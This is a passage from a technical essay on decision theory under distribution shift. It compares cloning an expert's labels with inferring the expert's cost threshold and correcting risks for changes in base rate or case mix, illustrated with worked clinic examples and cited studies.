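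Recalibration adjusts a score until it matches the observed frequency of some event. The clone's score already matches the frequency of treatment. If the analyst has outcome data, they can recalibrate the score to the frequency of disease instead, using the disease rates of 45.4% among treated patients and 2.7% among untreated patients.

| Score x | Risk q(x) | Clone's score | Clone's score recalibrated to disease | Best label for c = 0.5 |
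|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.454 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.454 | 0 |
| 2.6 | 0.860 | 1 | 0.454 | 1 |

The recalibrated figures are correct as averages, but they give the patients who score 0.7 and 2.6 the same risk. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating a score and applying the threshold c gives the best decisions available from that score alone. For the second doctor, that means treating nobody, because 0.454 is below his threshold of 0.5. Under his costs, treating nobody has an expected cost of 100 per 1,000 patients, compared with 118 for copying the first doctor and 56 for the best rule based on the test score.

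Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the variation in true risk among cases that share a score. They show that it can do the most harm when the group's average risk is close to the threshold, as it is here. In their experiments with six pre-trained models and 14 hate-speech datasets, elaborate recalibration methods helped no more than a simple one. Methods that used the text's features, such as retraining the model's last layer, did better.

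A clone can lose information about risk in its internal representation as well as in its final score. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, considers a model whose representation keeps only what a yes-or-no decision requires. Such a representation can merge cases with risks of 0.51 and 0.99, and nothing trained on top of it can separate them. Real networks often keep more than the minimum, so a clone's inner layers may still contain information about risk even when its output does not.

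Under some conditions, an analyst can convert the probability of an expert's label into a risk. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical example from breast imaging, where the categories record a radiologist's assessment. A model assigns a scan a 70% chance of being "probably benign" and a 30% chance of being in the next category up. If 1% of lesions in the first category and 6% in the second are cancers, the scan's risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. That exceeds the 2% ceiling for "probably benign", even though this is the most likely category.

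The calculation assumes that the scan provides no further information about cancer once the category is known. The equivalent assumption is badly wrong at the clinic, because the test score is still highly informative among treated patients, whose risks run from 0.1 to nearly 1.

### The excess cost of any rule

To compare the two methods in a target, we need to know how much any given rule costs there. As before, a rule h adds nothing where it agrees with the threshold rule, and it adds the gap between q(x) and c where it departs from it. Here q(x) is the risk in the target, so averaging over the target's cases gives

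excess cost of h = average of |q(x) − c| over all cases, counting 0 where h agrees with the threshold rule.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński obtain this expression in one of their proofs, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive it from a formula for the difference between any two rules. The formula uses risks, not outcomes, so if the doctor leaves a patient with a risk of 0.05 untreated, her decision has no excess cost even if the patient turns out to be ill. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) objects to grading decisions by their outcomes because outcomes depend partly on chance.

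The formula also shows that the average error in a set of probabilities doesn't determine how good the decisions are. When c = 0.1, an estimate of 0.6 for a patient whose risk is 0.9 doesn't change the decision, but the much smaller error of estimating 0.09 for a patient whose risk is 0.11 reverses it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that estimate whether an action will cause a hazard, and uses the same formula to measure the loss from allowing or rejecting the wrong actions.

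### A guarantee for the inferred-cost method

The inferred-cost method treats a patient when the estimated target risk q̂(x) is at least the inferred cost ĉ. Suppose it treats someone whom the threshold rule would leave untreated. Then q̂(x) ≥ ĉ but q(x) < c, and the mistake costs c − q(x). Because q̂(x) − ĉ is zero or more, adding it can't make the total smaller:

c − q(x) ≤ (c − ĉ) + (q̂(x) − q(x)) ≤ |ĉ − c| + |q̂(x) − q(x)|.

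The same argument with the signs reversed covers patients whom the method wrongly leaves untreated. Averaging over the target's cases gives

excess cost ≤ |ĉ − c| + average of |q̂(x) − q(x)|.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński prove the guarantee for the case where c is known exactly, and the first term allows for error in inferring c. The guarantee assumes that the expert's c is the same in the target as in the source.

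With perfect risk estimates and ĉ = 0.12, the excess cost can't exceed 20 per 1,000 patients in any target. It would approach 20 only if nearly every patient had a risk just under 0.12, because the method would leave them all untreated. At the original clinic, the excess cost is 0.3 per 1,000.

The term for the risks is often much larger. Suppose c is known but the analyst's model doubles the odds of disease at every score. At the original clinic, the average error in the risks would be 0.062, so the guarantee allows an excess cost of 62 per 1,000. The actual excess would be 2.9 per 1,000, because most of the errors are for patients far enough from the threshold that the decision stays the same.

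The two errors can cancel. If the analyst had used the same faulty model to infer the cost, ĉ would have been 0.18, and the rule would have reproduced the doctor's cutoff exactly. The guarantee would then allow an excess of 144 per 1,000, although the actual excess would be zero. The errors also cancel in a target only if the model doubles the odds there too.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński also connect the risk term to the log loss that analysts usually monitor. The average error in the risks is at most the square root of half the model's excess log loss (its log loss minus that of the true risks). An excess of 0.002 in the target limits the average error to about 0.032. The bound holds for every value of c, so one good risk model can serve both doctors at the clinic, while the analyst would need a separate clone for each.

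### Why source accuracy gives the clone no guarantee

A clone's accuracy on the source is how often it matches the doctor's labels on the source's cases. The excess-cost formula depends on the target's cases and risks, and source accuracy doesn't limit either.

Suppose a flexible clone has learned to treat everyone who scores between 0.59 and 4.6 but outputs 0 above 4.6, where it had hardly any files to learn from. Fewer than one patient in a thousand scores above 4.6, so the clone matches the doctor on more than 99.9% of patients. In a specialist ward that admits only patients with scores above 4.6, the clone would treat nobody. Every patient there has a risk of at least 0.997, so the excess cost would be at least 897 per 1,000 patients, and the maximum possible with c = 0.1 is 900.

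Perfect agreement doesn't help if the risks change. Suppose another clinic's laboratory reports the score with its sign reversed, so that diseased patients average −2 and healthy patients still average 0. A flawless clone would still treat people who score 0.59 or more, so it would treat 221 healthy patients per 1,000 and miss 199 of the 200 diseased ones, for an expected cost of 201. The expected cost would be 180 if nobody were treated and 36.5 under the best rule.

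An analyst who inferred c = 0.1 perfectly but kept the old formula for the risks would make the same decisions as the clone. Knowing the doctor's costs helps only after someone has estimated the risk that each score indicates at the new clinic. The analyst can do this without observing the doctor again, for example by following up some patients there.

Without new outcomes, the analyst has to assume something about what stayed the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that knowing everything about the source and the full distribution of cases in the target isn't enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target. The analyst's assumptions about the shift must also fix the risk of every case. One of the paper's examples uses two normal curves with variance 1, like those at the clinic.

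Suppose the scores at a new clinic look like a mixture of 95% from the curve centred on 0 and 5% from the curve centred on 2. If the base rate has changed, so that 5% of patients are now diseased, the best cutoff is 1.37 and the clone has an excess cost of 9.8 per 1,000. If instead the case mix has changed and each score carries the same risk as before, the clone's excess cost is zero. The scores alone fit both explanations equally well. An analyst who knew which was true could correct the risks for the new base rate under the first explanation, or reweight the old files to match the new case mix under the second.

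The clone also has a guarantee if three conditions hold: the doctor follows the threshold rule in the source, the risk of each case stays the same in the target, and no kind of case is more than ten times as common in the target as in the source. A clone that differs from the doctor on 0.1% of source patients then differs from the threshold rule on at most 1% of target patients. Each difference adds at most 0.9 to the cost, so the excess cost is at most 9 per 1,000 patients. The specialist ward breaks the third condition because scores above 4.6 are more than a thousand times as common there as in the source.

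A general impression that two populations are similar is a poor substitute for such conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a constructed case in which the risks stay the same and the populations are close on a standard measure of difference, yet the best source classifier fails completely in the target. In *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri instead assume that certain relationships between cases and classes hold in both populations. They work out when source data are enough, when the analyst also needs unlabelled target cases, and when those cases must be labelled.

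### Giving both methods the same data

The comparison so far unfairly favours inference, because inference uses records of who turned out to be ill and the plain clone does not. An experiment that gave only one method those records would partly measure the value of the records.

Suppose both analysts have the outcomes and the same risk model, and the second analyst now trains a clone with the estimated risk as its only input instead of the test score. In the ten files from the previous section, the labels switch between risks of 0.084 and 0.121, so a simple program that looks for one dividing point might choose the midpoint, 0.102. This is the same as the inferred-cost method. In a target, the clone would take the new risks as input and adjust its decisions accordingly.

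The outcomes account for only part of the difference. If the analyst gives the clone both the test score and the estimated risk, it can fit the source labels perfectly with a cutoff on either one. Each determines the other at the source, so the source data give no reason to prefer the risk. A clone that used the score would still treat a target patient whose score is 0.9 but whose risk is 0.05. Withholding the raw features gives the analyst a rule that adjusts to the target, but this assumes that those features affect the doctor's decision only through the risk.

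Outcome data can also be less informative than expert labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) discusses call workers who screen reports about children who may be in danger. These decisions have several aims, which a recorded outcome captures imperfectly. A model may estimate the risk of that outcome accurately and still omit something the workers rightly consider. Their labels might reflect it, in which case a plain clone could serve their aims better than a threshold on the estimated risk, at least while conditions stay the same.

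### Labels with no independent truth

For some labels, no fact could show that the expert is wrong. When a moderator removes rude comments, for example, a comment has no hidden rudeness that a later test could reveal, so the analyst has to choose what Y means before c can mean anything.

The trade-off we infer from a label depends on how we define Y. Suppose 30% of readers find a certain comment rude, and the moderator removes it. If Y is the reaction of one reader chosen at random, then q = 0.3 and the moderator's c is at most 0.3. This means she considers leaving up a comment that offends the reader at least 2.3 times as bad as removing one that the reader wouldn't have minded. If Y is instead the majority verdict of a large panel of such readers, q is almost 0, and removing the comment looks like a mistake for nearly any c.

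The analyst could also define Y as the moderator's own verdict. She would then never make an error, every q would be 0 or 1, and any c would fit. More usefully, the analyst could define Y as the verdict she would reach after careful thought and Ŷ as her quick decision during a shift. Her c would then describe which kind of hasty mistake she is more anxious to avoid, and the analyst could estimate q by asking her to reconsider a sample of comments.

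Using other people's judgements makes c depend on who they are. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes this problem for insurance claims, where an answer key would have to be built by asking specialists what they would choose, and so would vary with the specialists consulted. A panel from a stricter forum would raise q for many comments, so the same removals would imply a higher c.

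A number that experts call a risk may not be a probability of anything observable either. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring* (2018), a model learns to score bank customers for money-laundering risk from experts' choices among invented customer profiles. A bank could investigate everyone above a certain score, but that score would be a cutoff in the sense used for the clinic's test. We could infer a cost from it only if we could link the scores to how often customers launder money.

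If no definition of Y seems defensible, copying the labels is the more natural method, because the analyst wants to reproduce the expert's judgement itself. The clone still isn't guaranteed to match the expert in a new setting. A moderator's labels from a forum for close friends may be a poor guide to what she would remove from a forum for strangers, and the analyst can check this only by asking her to label some comments from the second forum.

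## When the base rate changes

Suppose the doctor moves from the clinic, where one patient in five has the disease, to a town where one in fifty does. Her test, her costs, and the distribution of scores in each group stay the same, so only the base rate changes.

### From 20% to 2%

Before the test, the odds of disease in the town are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1/49. A score of x multiplies them by the same factor as at the clinic, so

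odds of disease at score x = (1/49) · e^(2x − 2).

Treating has the lower expected cost once these odds exceed 1/9. Setting them equal to 1/9 gives e^(2x − 2) = 49/9, so x = 1 + ½ ln(49/9) ≈ 1.85. The cutoff moves from 0.59 to 1.85, while c stays at 0.1.

Of every 1,000 people in the town, 20 are diseased and 980 are healthy. The table counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, ten times their scaled costs of 0.1 and 0.9.

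| Rule | Healthy patients treated | Diseased patients missed | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, cutoff 0.59 | 980 × 0.2761 = 270.6 | 20 × 0.0799 = 1.6 | 270.6 + 9 × 1.6 = 285 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 20 | 9 × 20 = 180 |
| Inferred cost, cutoff 1.85 | 980 × 0.03235 = 31.7 | 20 × 0.439 = 8.8 | 31.7 + 9 × 8.8 = 111 |

The clone does worse than treating nobody. It treats patients who score between the two cutoffs, 0.59 and 1.85, which gives 239 healthy people an unnecessary treatment and catches only 7 more diseased ones. A patient at the clone's cutoff has a risk of only 0.9% in the town, so that cutoff would be right only if a miss were 110 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating nobody is better than using the clone once the base rate falls below about 3.2%.

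Someone who monitored only total cost could miss the problem. After the move, the clone's total falls from the 365 per 1,000 that the doctor's rule cost at the clinic, measured on the same scale, because the town has fewer diseased patients to miss. But its excess cost rises from zero to 174.

The inferred-cost rule misses almost 9 of the 20 diseased patients. Catching 7 of those missed would mean treating 239 more healthy people, or about 34 for each extra patient caught, while a c of 0.1 justifies at most nine. If the doctor objected to missing so many patients, that would be evidence that her c is lower than 0.1.

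How far the cutoff moves depends on the test. *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) gives the general formula for two normal curves with variance 1. Measured from the midpoint between the two means, the cutoff is the log of the cost ratio (here ln(1/9)) minus the log of the prior odds, all divided by the distance between the means. The fall in the base rate from 20% to 2% divides the prior odds by 12.25, so it moves the cutoff by ln(12.25)/2 = 1.25. Copying is safer when the test leaves few patients in doubt. With the more accurate test, on which diseased patients average 4, the cutoff would move by only 0.63, and the clone's excess cost would be 20 instead of 174.

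### Correcting the risks

An analyst with real data seldom knows the two curves, but can use a model of the risk at the source instead. Elkan derived the correction for a new base rate, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The analyst divides a patient's odds by the old prior odds, which leaves only what the test contributed, and multiplies by the new prior odds to get the odds in the target. Here the two steps multiply the odds by (1/49)/(1/4) = 4/49. The analyst then converts the result to a risk and treats the patient if that risk is at least c.

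For the five patients whom the doctor treated among the ten files, the correction gives the following.

| Score x | Risk at the clinic | Risk in the town | Best label in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.121 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.170 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.357 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.649 | 0.131 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 0.860 | 0.334 | 1 |

The analyst could instead leave the risks uncorrected and raise the threshold. A patient whose risk in the town is 0.1 would have had a risk of 0.576 at the clinic, so treating everyone with an uncorrected risk of at least 0.576 gives the same labels. This threshold combines the doctor's c with the difference between the two populations, so the increase doesn't mean that her values have changed.

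The range of possible base rates also determines where the risk model has to be accurate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that putting each patient on the correct side of c is enough only while the base rate is fixed. If the base rate could fall anywhere in a range, the model's risks must match observed frequencies across a corresponding range. For a town with a base rate between 2% and 20%, that range runs from 0.1 to 0.576 on the clinic's scale. A model checked only around 0.1, where the doctor's labels switch, could fail in the town.

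Flores and colleagues also use the old records to estimate how a rule would perform under a new base rate. They weight each diseased patient in the clinic's files by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 and each healthy one by 0.98/0.8 = 1.225. With a cutoff of 1.85, the clinic would have had 25.9 false alarms and 87.9 misses per 1,000 patients. Reweighting changes these figures to 31.7 and 8.8, as in the first table. The analyst can therefore forecast the rule's cost before anyone in the town has been treated.

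### Estimating the new base rate

So far the analyst has known that the new base rate is 2%. Often the analyst has only the scores of the town's patients, without outcomes, and has to estimate the base rate. Counting how many patients a classifier labels positive is a poor way to do this. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that this "classify and count" approach gives biased estimates under some kinds of shift. In the town, the clone flags 28.9% of patients when 2% are diseased.

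The clone's flags can still yield the right answer if the analyst knows its error rates. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a method that works with any classifier, even a biased or uncalibrated one, provided that its outputs distinguish the classes at all. For two classes, the steps are:

1. On source patients with known outcomes, preferably ones not used for training, measure how often the classifier flags the diseased (here 92.0%) and the healthy (27.6%).
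2. Run the classifier on the target's patients and record the share it flags (28.9%).
3. Find the base rate π that would produce this share. Since 0.289 = 0.920π + 0.276(1 − π), π = (0.289 − 0.276)/(0.920 − 0.276) = 0.02.
4. Divide the new share of each class by the old one. This gives a weight of 0.1 for the diseased and 1.225 for the healthy. If sampling error makes a weight negative, set it to zero.

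With more classes, step 3 becomes a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of predicted against true classes). Lipton and colleagues use the weights to retrain the classifier. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) mentions that an analyst can also use the weights to update the existing probabilities directly, which is the odds correction above.

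Step 3 is the weak point because it divides a small difference by 0.644, which magnifies any error. With 1,000 patients from the town, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. Nearly one estimate in five would be zero or less. A classifier with a cutoff of 1.85 would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points because it would flag fewer healthy patients by chance.

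The other common method uses the risks themselves instead of yes-or-no flags. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had in mind classifiers trained on unrepresentative samples, such as case-control studies. Their procedure needs no retraining and is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing classes and re-estimating the base rate:

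1. Start with the source's base rate, 0.2, as the guess.
2. Correct every target patient's risk from the source's base rate to the current guess.
3. Average the corrected risks. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the town, the first average is 0.112. Correcting the original risks to that figure and averaging again gives 0.073, the next pass gives 0.053, and with enough patients the sequence settles at 0.02. The analyst then applies c to the corrected risks from the final round. EM uses the size of each score, so its standard error with 1,000 patients is about 0.9 points, less than half that of counting the clone's flags. In a conference paper from the previous year, Latinne (2001) and the same colleagues reported that the procedure raised a logistic regression's classification rate by 5.8% in labelling maps from remote-sensing data.

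### Calibration and the estimated base rate

EM is precise because it assumes the predicted risks are correct. Suppose the analyst's model doubles the odds of disease at every score, as in the earlier examples. EM would then estimate a base rate of about 11% instead of 2%, even with unlimited patients. Even if the analyst knew that c was 0.1, the resulting cutoff would be 0.58, no better than the clone's. The confusion-matrix method would still give 2%, because it counts flags and corrects for their measured error rates.

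Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, simulated distortions of this kind. They drew scores from pairs of normal curves with variance 1, such as the pair with means 0 and 2, and trained a logistic regression on 1,000 cases. They tested estimators of the base rate on 1,010 samples whose true base rates ran from 0 to 100%. In the calibration experiment, which used means of 0 and 1.5, they added a constant of up to 5 to every predicted log odds. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds. Adding a constant changes the probabilities but keeps them in the same order.

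Estimators that sorted the probabilities into fixed-width bins became less accurate as the distortion grew, and their 90% intervals contained the true base rate less often. Igiraneza and colleagues' own estimator, which learns how diseased and healthy cases are spread across bins, had the same problem with fixed-width bins. It was unaffected when each bin held an equal number of cases with known classes, since such bins depend only on the order of the scores. EM also remained accurate, but they first recalibrated its inputs on cases with known classes. On real data, which included HIV sequences and product reviews, EM was often at least as accurate as their method. These results support using EM with recalibration but provide little support for using it on raw scores.

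In a second study, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how much the recalibration contributes. They tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over whatever options the user lists, and resampled five public datasets to simulate new class shares. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 0.271 under moderate shift. EM alone lowered the gap to 0.254. Recalibrating on cases with known classes and then applying EM lowered it to 0.071, so most of the error came from miscalibration that predated the shift.

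Jev has no training base rate for a given task, so Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the model's average prediction on source cases. Starting from the true class shares made calibration worse than no correction on the two datasets where the models were most biased. The clinic example shows why this can happen. The model with doubled odds predicts an average risk of 26.2% there instead of 20%. If the analyst enters 26.2% as the old base rate, the division removes part of the model's bias, and EM settles at 5.4% instead of 11%. That is still far from 2%, and correcting the model on patients with known outcomes would be better.

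### Why the correction fails on a clone's score

An analyst with only a clone might try the same correction on its score. This has no effect on the clone of a consistent doctor, because its scores are all 0 or 1, and multiplying odds of zero or infinity by 4/49 doesn't change them. The cost therefore remains 285. Jev has a milder form of this problem. It gives the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset, and Iqbal and colleagues note that EM can't repair those.

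EM doesn't find the disease's base rate from the clone's scores either. The clone's average score is 0.405 at the clinic and 0.289 in the town. EM would move from 0.405 to 0.289 on its first pass and stop there. That figure is a correct estimate of how often the doctor's old rule would give a yes in the town.

Adjusting the odds does change a clone with intermediate scores, but it helps little. For the doctor whose cutoff varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, multiplying the clone's odds by 4/49 and keeping the usual threshold of 0.5 would move the cutoff to 0.88, because the doctor treats 12.25 times as often as she doesn't at that point. The cost would be 209, still worse than treating nobody. How far the cutoff moves depends on how erratic the doctor was, which has nothing to do with how common the disease is.

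The correction assumes that each class has the same mix of scores in the source and the target. This holds for diseased and healthy patients, but not for the patients the doctor treats and those she doesn't. At the clinic, 45.4% of the people above her cutoff were diseased, compared with 6.4% in the town, so the treated group now has a different mix of scores. But the probability that she treats a patient with a given score stays the same while she keeps her cutoff, so changing the clone's score would make it a worse prediction of her labels. If she did adjust to the rarer disease, her cutoff would move, and rescaling the odds that she treats would not reproduce that.

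Reweighting the clone's training data also fails. The analyst could count each diseased patient 0.1 times and each healthy one 1.225 times, but every patient above 0.59 would still be labeled 1, so the retrained clone would learn the same cutoff. A doctor in the town who considered a miss 110 times as bad as a false alarm would also use that cutoff, so the analyst can't separate the costs from the base rate using the labels alone.

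Outcomes from the clinic help a little. The analyst can use them to recalibrate the clone's score to the probability of disease, which is 0.454 for treated patients and 0.027 for the others. The base-rate correction is then valid and lowers these probabilities to 0.064 and 0.002. Both are below 0.1, so the best decision is to treat nobody, at a cost of 180. The remaining gap of 69 to the inferred-cost rule comes from differences in risk among treated patients, which the clone does not record.

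### What an error in the base rate costs

Estimates of the base rate are never exact, so it matters how quickly the results get worse as the error in the estimate grows. The table gives the results when the true base rate in the town is 2%, c is 0.1 and everything else is correct.

| Assumed base rate | Cutoff | Cost per 1,000 | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.55 | 133 | 22 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 118 | 7 |
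| 2% | 1.85 | 111 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.64 | 114 | 3 |
| 4% | 1.49 | 122 | 11 |
| 8% | 1.12 | 162 | 52 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 285 | 174 |

Assuming a base rate that is twice or half the true one costs about 10 per 1,000, a small part of the 174 that the analyst gains by correcting at all. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan prove that for small errors the excess cost grows with the square of the error in the log odds. A small error only affects patients near the cutoff, for whom the two decisions cost nearly the same. A larger error affects more patients and also costs more for each of them. For the town, the approximation is 17.7 times the squared error. It gives 9 for an assumed base rate of 4%, close to the true 11, but 111 for an assumed rate of 20%, well below the true 174.

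EM on 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.9 points, so its estimate of the base rate will usually fall between 1% and 3%, at an excess cost of 7 or less. An estimate from the clone's flags could easily be zero, and the analyst would then treat nobody. After a change this large, a somewhat uncertain new estimate is a better bet than the old base rate. When the base rate may not have changed, Lipton and colleagues recommend first testing whether the classifier's outputs differ between source and target, because an unnecessary correction adds noise.

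### When the sick or the healthy no longer look the same

The correction relies on the distribution of scores within each class staying the same. Lipton and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, more people with a cough have pneumonia, but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. They add that the assumption fails if an unrecorded factor affects both the class and the features. How early in an illness people see a doctor could be such a factor.

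Suppose the town's residents come in earlier, while the disease is still mild, so that diseased patients have an average score of 1 instead of 2. The base rate is 2% and the analyst knows it. At a score of 3, the corrected risk is 53%, but the true risk is 20%. The analyst keeps the cutoff of 1.85 and expects a cost of 111. The actual cost is 176, hardly better than the 180 for treating nobody. Most of the extra cost is unavoidable, because the test now separates the groups badly and even the best cutoff, 2.19, would cost 173. The analyst's decisions are therefore only slightly worse than the best possible, but they save the town 4 per 1,000 instead of the promised 69.

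A change in healthy patients can do far more damage, because nearly everyone in the town is healthy. Suppose instead that a common, harmless condition raises healthy patients' scores by half a point on average, while diseased patients still average 2. The clone now flags 47% of the town. The confusion-matrix method counts the extra flags as disease and estimates a base rate of 30%. The analyst therefore lowers the cutoff to 0.32, which costs 570. Leaving the clone alone would cost about 467, and the best cutoff would cost 146.

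Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no outcomes. The analyst applies the estimated weights to the source's patients and compares their features with those of the target's patients. The check works well for the harmless condition, where the analyst would predict that 17% of the town will score above 2, but only 7.5% do. For the milder disease, an analyst who had estimated the base rate from the clone's flags would predict 2.8% and observe 2.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce among 1,000 patients. Following up a few dozen diseased patients in the town and looking at their scores would be a much stronger test.

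If the source data already contained both mild and severe cases, the analyst might be able to model the change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses, assumes that only their proportions change, and re-estimates those proportions from unlabelled target cases. In the town, the method could lower the share of severe disease separately from the share of mild disease, but it could not handle a form of the disease that was absent from the clinic's data.

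### Costs in training or in the threshold

The procedure above trains a risk model without using costs and applies the inferred c at the end. The analyst could instead build the costs into training by making errors on diseased patients count nine times as much. A patient with a risk of 0.1 then gets a score of 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.5 reproduces the doctor's rule. Elkan showed how to get the same effect by changing the share of negative examples in the training data, which here means keeping one healthy patient in nine. He nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and basing decisions on the resulting probabilities.

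With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice would make no difference, since dividing the weighted model's odds by nine recovers the risk. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice matters for real networks. They trained models on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small images, with one class weighted 99 times as heavily as any other, then trained the same models without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. For each comparison, they ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted objective.

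For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.805 with weights in training and 0.749 with the later adjustment, which is 7% lower. A measure of the quality of the final classifications, using the same weights, rose from 0.292 to 0.309. The later adjustment had the lower average loss in all seven comparisons, and in six of them its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The advantage in final classifications was smaller and less consistent. Two of the other chest conditions showed no difference on average. For pictures of cats, the loss fell by 27% but the classifications improved by only 0.1%.

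Autor and colleagues explain the result by how the weights affect learning. With a weight of 99, a case with a risk of 0.1 should get a score of 0.92, and one with a risk of 0.5 should get 0.99. These scores are so close that the model gains little from learning to tell the cases apart, although a decision may later depend on the difference. The experiments used extreme weights and only two kinds of image data, so the size of the effect at nine to one is unknown.

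Whatever the size of that effect, keeping the costs out of training has a practical advantage for an analyst who expects the base rate to change. Both doctors can use the same risk model at the clinic and in the town without retraining it. For the colleague with c = 0.5, correcting the base rate to 2% moves the cutoff from 1.69 to 2.95.

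## When the mix of cases changes

A change in case mix does not change the risk at any score. The threshold rule compares q(x) with c for one patient at a time, and neither number depends on how many similar patients the clinic sees. The best label for each case is therefore the same in the source and the target. If the doctor follows the threshold rule, a perfect clone of her has no excess cost in the target.

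Suppose the clinic starts to receive more referrals, and the share of its patients who score above 1 rises from 30% to 50%, while the scores on each side of 1 are distributed as before. The share of diseased patients rises from 20% to 31%, but a patient who scores 0.59 still has a risk of 0.1, so the clone should keep its cutoff of 0.59. An analyst who noticed only the rise in disease might apply the base-rate correction and lower the cutoff to 0.31. With the lower cutoff, the clinic would treat 59 more healthy people and catch 5 more diseased ones per 1,000 patients. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, as in the town, the excess cost is 14. Copying is easiest to defend under this kind of change because the original cutoff is still correct.

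### How a clone can still fail

This argument requires a clone that gives the doctor's label to every case in the target, which agreement in the source doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the doctor also uses only body temperature to decide who needs urgent treatment, again with c = 0.1. The source is a summer clinic and the target is a winter shelter. To keep the arithmetic simple, each patient has one of three temperatures.

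| Temperature | Risk | Share in summer | Share in winter | Winter share ÷ summer share | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 0.40 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| 37 °C | 0.02 | 89% | 79% | 0.89 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 0.30 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |

The doctor treats patients who are dangerously cold or dangerously hot. A clone with only one cutoff can't represent this rule. In summer, its best option is to treat everyone above, say, 39 °C, which agrees with her on 99% of patients. In winter, the clone leaves every hypothermic patient untreated. Each of these decisions has an excess cost of 9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 3.0, for a total of 600 per 1,000 patients.

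A clone that allows two cutoffs avoids this problem but needs enough hypothermic patients to learn from. If only one summer patient in 1,000 were hypothermic, there would be a 37% chance that 1,000 files contained none. If they contained exactly one, a mistake by the doctor on that patient could determine how the clone treated a fifth of the winter patients.

If the summer clinic never sees hypothermic patients, the clone learns only the upper danger limit, no matter how many files it trains on. It may still agree with the doctor on every summer patient.

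### Weighting the source cases

Importance weighting can help the clone that is too simple. The analyst multiplies the loss on each source case by a weight w(x), which is the frequency of such cases in the target divided by their frequency in the source. The source frequency then cancels:

sum of p_source(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = sum of p_target(x) · loss(x).

The weighted average over the source therefore equals the ordinary average over the target if the source contains every kind of case found in the target. The standard reference for the method is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

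In 1,000 summer files, the clone with an upper cutoff mislabels the 10 patients at 32 °C. Each has a weight of 20, so its weighted errors total 200. A clone that treats everyone below a cutoff of 35 °C mislabels the 100 patients at 40 °C, but each has a weight of 0.1, so its weighted errors total 10. Weighted training therefore selects the lower cutoff, which reduces the excess cost in winter from 600 to 20 per 1,000.

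If the clone allows two cutoffs, weighting is unnecessary. The doctor's rule makes no errors on her own labels, so it has the lowest total error whatever the weights.

The same reasoning applies to a risk model trained on outcomes. The true probability minimises the expected log loss at each x, so a model that can represent the true probabilities everywhere minimises its average loss by matching them, however often each x occurs (derived in Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). Statisticians call such a model correctly specified, and the logistic regression at the original clinic is an example.

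If the model is correctly specified, weighting the cases usually makes the estimate less precise. A rough measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 summer files it is 213, because the ten coldest patients have a fifth of the total weight.

Shimodaira showed that, with a correctly specified model and unlimited data, no weighted version of maximum likelihood beats the unweighted one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that, for a broad class of such models and enough data, no other method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The target still affects how much data the analyst needs. In their linear-regression example with a single feature, the analyst needs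 ten times as many source cases to reach the same accuracy when the feature's mean moves by three standard deviations.

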